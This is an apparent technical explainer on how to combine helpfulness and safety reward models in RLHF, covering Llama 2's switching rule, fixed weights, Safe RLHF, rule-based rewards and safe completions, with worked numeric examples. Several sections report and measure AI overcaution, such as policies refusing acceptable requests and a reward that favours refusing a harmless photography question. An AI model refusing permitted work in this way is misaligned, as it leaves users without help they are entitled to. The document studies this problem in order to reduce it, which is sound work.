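A team should examine its data before deciding whether to train two reward models. If the comparisons contain many faulty labels, or few cases in which refusing was a mistake, two models will learn the same faults as one. In Ji and colleagues' results, better data with a single preference beat weaker data with two models every time. A team whose assistant has one recognisable, recurring problem should also try adding a small batch of corrective comparisons, as InternLM2's developers did.

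If the problem remains, the team can run the test that Meta did not publish. This means training three reward models with the same base and settings, one for each objective and one on all the data. Where safety labels exist, the mixed model should also get the extra loss term on its safety comparisons, or the test won't separate the effect of splitting the data from the effect of the term. The team would then compare the models' accuracy on clearly different pairs and on borderline prompts, because Meta's two models were less than two points apart on the full safety test but had very different error rates on the clearest pairs.

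A large difference on those clear cases is a good reason to train two models. It is more likely with small base models, judging by the losses that Bai and colleagues and Tanwar and Atanasova measured at different sizes. If the mixed model is within a point of both specialists, the second model is probably not worth maintaining for its accuracy alone.

Even then, some teams have reasons to train two models. Their annotators may have labelled every pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Safe RLHF. A single score can't satisfy both labels when they disagree, so the team needs either two models or one model that is told which criterion to apply. Other teams are likely to need to change the balance between the two criteria, because their company serves several groups of users or expects to revise its policy on sensitive requests.

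A team may also need to know whether an answer is acceptable at all, for example to block the worst answers however useful they are. This requires a separate safety score with a fixed threshold, and comparisons alone won't provide that threshold. Labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe can also improve recall, which rose 17 points with Meta's auxiliary loss. A team without such labels should collect them before it trains a second model for this purpose.

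A single model is better for a team that can't keep two sets of labels up to date or properly test a rule for combining scores. Meta's safety model gave 0.92 to an answer that mistook a dessert for a sexual activity, and a badly chosen rule could let a score like that outweigh a low helpfulness score.

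## Combining helpfulness and safety scores

A team with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety has two scores for every answer and needs a rule to combine them into a training signal. This rule determines how much helpfulness the assistant gives up for safety, as the share of harmlessness comparisons does when a single reward model is trained on both kinds of data. No rule can correct a wrong score, and with some rules the result also depends on another ratio, such as the proportion of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning.

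### Llama 2's switch

Meta's rule uses only one of the two scores for each answer. Meta tagged the prompts in its data that might draw out an unsafe answer, and then applied this rule:

- if the prompt has a tag, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score

It then converted the chosen score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to an unbounded scale with the formula ln(s / (1 − s)), and standardised the results to balance them with the KL penalty.

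The two answers on which Meta's models disagreed, an explanation of Ponzi schemes and a refusal to help sell cars that don't run, show how much depends on the tag:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used with a tag | Score used without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi explanation | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Car-fraud refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

On the unbounded scale, the tag lowers the Ponzi explanation's score from 3.89 to −1.32 and raises the car-fraud refusal's score from −1.39 to 2.94. If a refusal to explain Ponzi schemes got the same scores as the car-fraud refusal, training would strongly favour refusing when the Ponzi prompt is tagged and explaining when it is not, even though each reward model's scores for the two answers would be the same in both cases.

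The helpfulness score also has no effect when a prompt is tagged. For the "sex in a pan" question, the answer about food scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness, while the warning against sexual activities scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If Meta's process tagged that prompt because of the word "sex", the warning would score higher even though it misunderstands the question. Without a tag, the answer about food would score higher.

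The threshold is meant to catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe (precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers (recall). (The 90% recall in Meta's test of its extra loss term presumably came from a higher cutoff.) When the threshold misses an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt, the policy's reward depends on how helpful that answer is.

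The precision would probably be lower on everyday requests. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe, and if the test set was similar, the threshold flagged roughly 5% of its safe answers. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, the threshold would flag 55 of them and about 530 safe ones. The real number of false alarms may be much smaller, since a safe answer about cooking should score higher than a safe answer to an adversarial prompt.

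The rule also creates a sudden drop at the threshold. If an untagged answer has a helpfulness score of 0.98, lowering its safety score from 0.16 to 0.14 changes the score used in training from 0.98 to 0.14. That is below the car-fraud refusal's helpfulness score of 0.20, so such a small change could reverse which answer training favours.

The choice of score matters because the two models can disagree. *Llama 2* plots both scores for answers in the safety test set, and the plot has visible groups of safe answers with low helpfulness scores and unsafe answers with high ones. The outcome for such answers depends on which score the rule picks, so a team that copies the rule should test its tags on borderline prompts as carefully as it tests its reward models. Meta doesn't report how accurate its own tags were.

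### Fixed weights

A weighted sum uses both scores for every answer and needs no tags. With a helpfulness reward and a cost that rises with harm, it is:

total = reward − k × cost

The weight k has a similar role to the harmlessness share, but it is hard to find a value that works for every kind of request. In this invented example, costs below zero count as safe:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Total at k = 1 | Total at k = 1.5 | Total at k = 3 |
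|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary request: instructions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Burglary request: refusal | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Photography question: answer | 4 | −1 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Photography question: refusal | 0 | −3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |

At a weight of 1, the burglary instructions score highest. At a weight of 3, the assistant learns to refuse the photography question, even though the answer is already safe, because the sum keeps increasing as the cost falls below zero. Only weights between 1.33 and 2 give the right result for both requests.

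The right weight also depends on the scale of each model's scores. If a retrained cost model produced score gaps twice as large, the same weight would count safety twice as heavily. A team therefore has to recheck the weight whenever it updates either model.

### Safe RLHF's limit on average cost

Safe RLHF asks the developer to choose a limit on harm, and adjusts the weight during training to meet it. Dai and colleagues would ideally keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average:

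maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a margin that the developer can raise to make the limit stricter. Training turns the limit into a penalty with a multiplier m, which can't go below zero:

objective = average reward − m × (average cost + d)

The policy is trained to raise this objective, while m rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. A simple version of the update is:

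new m = old m + step size × (average cost + d)

Take the burglary and photography requests again, in equal numbers, with d at zero, a step size of 0.2 and m at 1.3.

1. The burglary instructions still score slightly higher than the refusal, so the policy gives them, and it also answers the photography question. The average cost is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and m rises to 1.4.
2. The burglary refusal now scores higher, and the photography answer still beats its refusal. The average cost falls to −1, so m drops to 1.2.

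When m is 1.2, the burglary instructions again have the higher combined score, so m will keep moving above and below 1.33. In practice, a policy changes gradually and can settle on a mixture of answers that just meets the limit.

That mixture shows the weakness of limiting only the average cost. The policy could answer two thirds of the burglary requests with instructions and still have an average cost of zero, because the safe photography answers offset them. If every prompt were a burglary request, the same limit would allow instructions only one third of the time. The limit therefore becomes looser as the ratio of harmful to ordinary prompts falls. Setting d to 1 would rule out the instructions altogether in the evenly mixed example.

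To test the moving multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights and had GPT-4 compare each with the starting model. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

This is good evidence that the adjustment is useful, but testing seven widely spaced weights doesn't rule out another fixed weight that works as well. In the invented example, a weight of 1.5 clearly favors the right answers to both requests, but weights of 1 and 2 don't. Later theory, described below, also implies that a well-chosen fixed weight can reach the same ideal policy as a limit on average cost. The main practical benefit may be that Safe RLHF finds a suitable weight in a single training run.

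### Stricter limits, and limits at answer time

Three later methods from overlapping teams, based mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, build on Safe RLHF, and each addresses a different weakness in it. They are only part of the research on constrained training.

One weakness is that a policy may meet the limit on its training prompts and exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin during training and then test the finished policy on prompts they have held back. The test calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

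upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

The value t depends on the confidence level the developer chooses, and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence with a large sample. If the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 4, the bound with 4,000 answers is −0.02, which is below a limit of zero, so the policy passes. With 1,000 answers the bound is +0.06, so the method returns no policy, and the developer has to collect more data or go back to the earlier model.

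In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would complete 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time. In GPT-4 evaluations of answers to 100 test prompts, the new method beat Safe RLHF by 55 wins to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with the rest tied.

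The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. It offers no protection if the cost model is wrong. The researchers also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, so a limit of zero has no clear meaning.

A second weakness is that an acceptable average can hide a few very harmful answers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new policy's full range of costs with a reference model's. They sort both models' costs from lowest to highest, measure how much lower the new policy's cost is at each position, and require the total improvement to reach a set level. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change these differences, so the method avoids the problem with the zero point.

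The new policy can meet the requirement even if it is worse at some positions, because those positions count as zero. Suppose the reference model's four costs are −2, 0, 1 and 6, and the new policy's are −5, −3, −2 and 7. The average improvement is 2.25, although the worst answer has become more harmful. The method lets developers reduce this risk by giving more weight to the highest costs. The paper reports that the method produces less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful prompts, and that the answers are similarly helpful.

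The third method applies the limit when the assistant answers, without retraining it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several answers and the system picks the one with the highest reward − m × cost. A search on a small set of prompts finds the smallest multiplier m that keeps the average cost within the limit. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, such a multiplier gives the best possible policy for a limit on average cost with a KL penalty. This result makes a well-chosen fixed weight look better than Dai and colleagues' experiment suggests.

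For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the search produced a multiplier of 0.6. Lower values broke the limit, and higher ones met it but made the answers less helpful than necessary. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance of the methods tested. Choosing among several answers also requires more computation for every reply, so the method suits a team that expects to change its limit often or can't retrain its model.

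The second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave similar ratings whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation). Alternatively, the multiplier may have changed the scores more than it changed anything a reader would notice. Human ratings would help settle this.

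### Written rules in place of safety comparisons

OpenAI's rule-based rewards keep an ordinary helpfulness reward model but replace the safety model with written rules. Mu and colleagues first decided which requests call for a brief refusal, a gentler refusal (for example, when a user mentions self-harm) or a full answer. They then broke good and bad responses down into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the total is:

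total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) over the statements

For a request that the assistant should refuse, the helpfulness model might give dangerous instructions 3 points, a judgemental refusal 1 and a polite refusal 0.5. If the rules add −5, −1 and +1, the totals are −2, 0 and 1.5, which correctly puts the polite refusal first and the dangerous instructions last.

The researchers fitted the weights on about 6,700 prompts with four machine-written answers each. The rules determined the correct order of the answers, and the fitting procedure penalised any pair in which the better answer scored less than one point above the worse one. There are only about 20 weights per response type, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

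The table compares the resulting policy with the two that OpenAI trained without rules. The last two columns use safe prompts from XSTest and unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Safety training | Human evaluation: no unsafe content | Human evaluation: acceptable requests not refused | XSTest: safe prompts not refused | WildChat: no unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
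| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that came with the human comparisons, but unsafe answers on WildChat rose from 0.2% to 4.0%. OpenAI prefers the rules based on a measure that weighs safety and compliance equally, but a developer more concerned about dangerous answers might not.

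Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model trained with human safety data, which favoured refusals. In a smaller policy, this cut over-refusals from about 25% to 8%, but raised unsafe answers from 0.7% to about 4%. These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, since they otherwise contradict its main results. Rules can therefore correct a reward model that favours refusals, and a team can try adding them before relabelling its data.

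OpenAI's first policy trained on human comparisons refused every acceptable request in the evaluation, even though only 1% of the data was safety data. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the safety data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added a bad refusal to every acceptable request and retrained, and all the results above for human comparisons come from this corrected version. Rules avoid this problem because the grader can penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

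Rules still depend on a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the next largest 75%, and policies trained with weaker graders refused acceptable requests more often. The main experiments used equal numbers of requests to refuse outright and requests to answer. Changing that ratio traded safety against over-refusal, much as changing the ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness comparisons would.

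### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to keep two scores apart. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (June 2026) applies one reward to the reasoning and an opposing one to the answer. Considering how a request could be harmful is meant to help the model tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

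On harmful prompts, a moderation classifier rates the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately. The reward for the reasoning increases as it explores harmful possibilities, up to a cap of 0.3, and the reward for the answer increases with its safety. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and another language model's rating of helpfulness.

Adding the two rewards together and applying the total to the whole text did not work well. Answers quickly became as safe as they could be, and after that only more harmful reasoning could increase the total. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards solved the problem.

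The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer borderline prompts. A model trained with a reward for the answer alone scored 0.892, and an earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The combined measure is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, while one that handled half of each kind of prompt correctly would score only 0.50, so it is better to read the rates for resisting attacks and answering borderline prompts separately.

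This approach still requires knowing which training prompts are harmful, because that determines which rewards apply. It also trains a model to write harmful material in its reasoning, so a developer would have to think carefully before showing that reasoning to users.

### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach again for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes it rely too much on how a request is worded. In their example, a user asks for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the details when the question looked like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details from the engineering version, but suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and other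 ways it could help.

The first stage of training teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each response from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. Safety can take intermediate values for minor violations. The invented scores below show how a product differs from an average:

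| Response to a request with both safe and harmful uses | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the scores gives no reward to a response with a safety score of zero, however helpful it is, and little reward to a bare refusal. This encourages the policy to produce the third kind of response, unlike a rule that only rewards correct refusals. But in this example, the dangerous details still score higher than the bare refusal. If the policy never produces a good alternative, training could push it towards the details, so the safety model must give clearly dangerous answers a score very close to zero.

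OpenAI tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. In the first comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, while safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues also report more helpful answers and less severe mistakes.

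Two details make the gain in helpfulness harder to interpret. The researchers rated helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe, so the two models' ratings cover different sets of answers. The new training changed the example responses as well as the reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from multiplying the scores.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

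### What each method still needs from comparisons

None of these methods makes good comparisons unnecessary, but they need different kinds.

| Method | What sets the balance | What it needs from comparisons | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's switch | Prompt tags and a threshold | Helpfulness and safety comparisons for two models | Accurate tags, and labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe |
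| Fixed weight | One number | Both kinds of comparison | A new check of the weight after each model update |
| Safe RLHF | A limit on average cost | Both kinds, preferably for the same pairs of answers | Safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point |
| Rule-based rewards | Written rules and the mix of prompts | Human helpfulness comparisons and machine-written safety comparisons | A strong grader and a few hundred labelled answers |
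| Competing rewards | The division into harmful and harmless prompts | The comparisons behind a general reward model | A moderation classifier |
| Safe completions | A written safety policy and the product of two scores | Pairs of safe answers that differ in usefulness, if the team trains its helpfulness model on comparisons | A safety model that recognises degrees of harm |

Pairs in which both answers are safe become more valuable under most of these rules, because once a policy has stopped giving dangerous answers, the remaining task is to identify the safe answer that helps the user most.

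Borderline prompts still matter as much as they do for a mixed reward model. Suppose the cost model associated the word "shoot" with violence and gave the photography answer a cost of 2 instead of −1. That answer would then have the same reward and cost as the burglary instructions, so the two would get the same combined score whatever the weight or multiplier.
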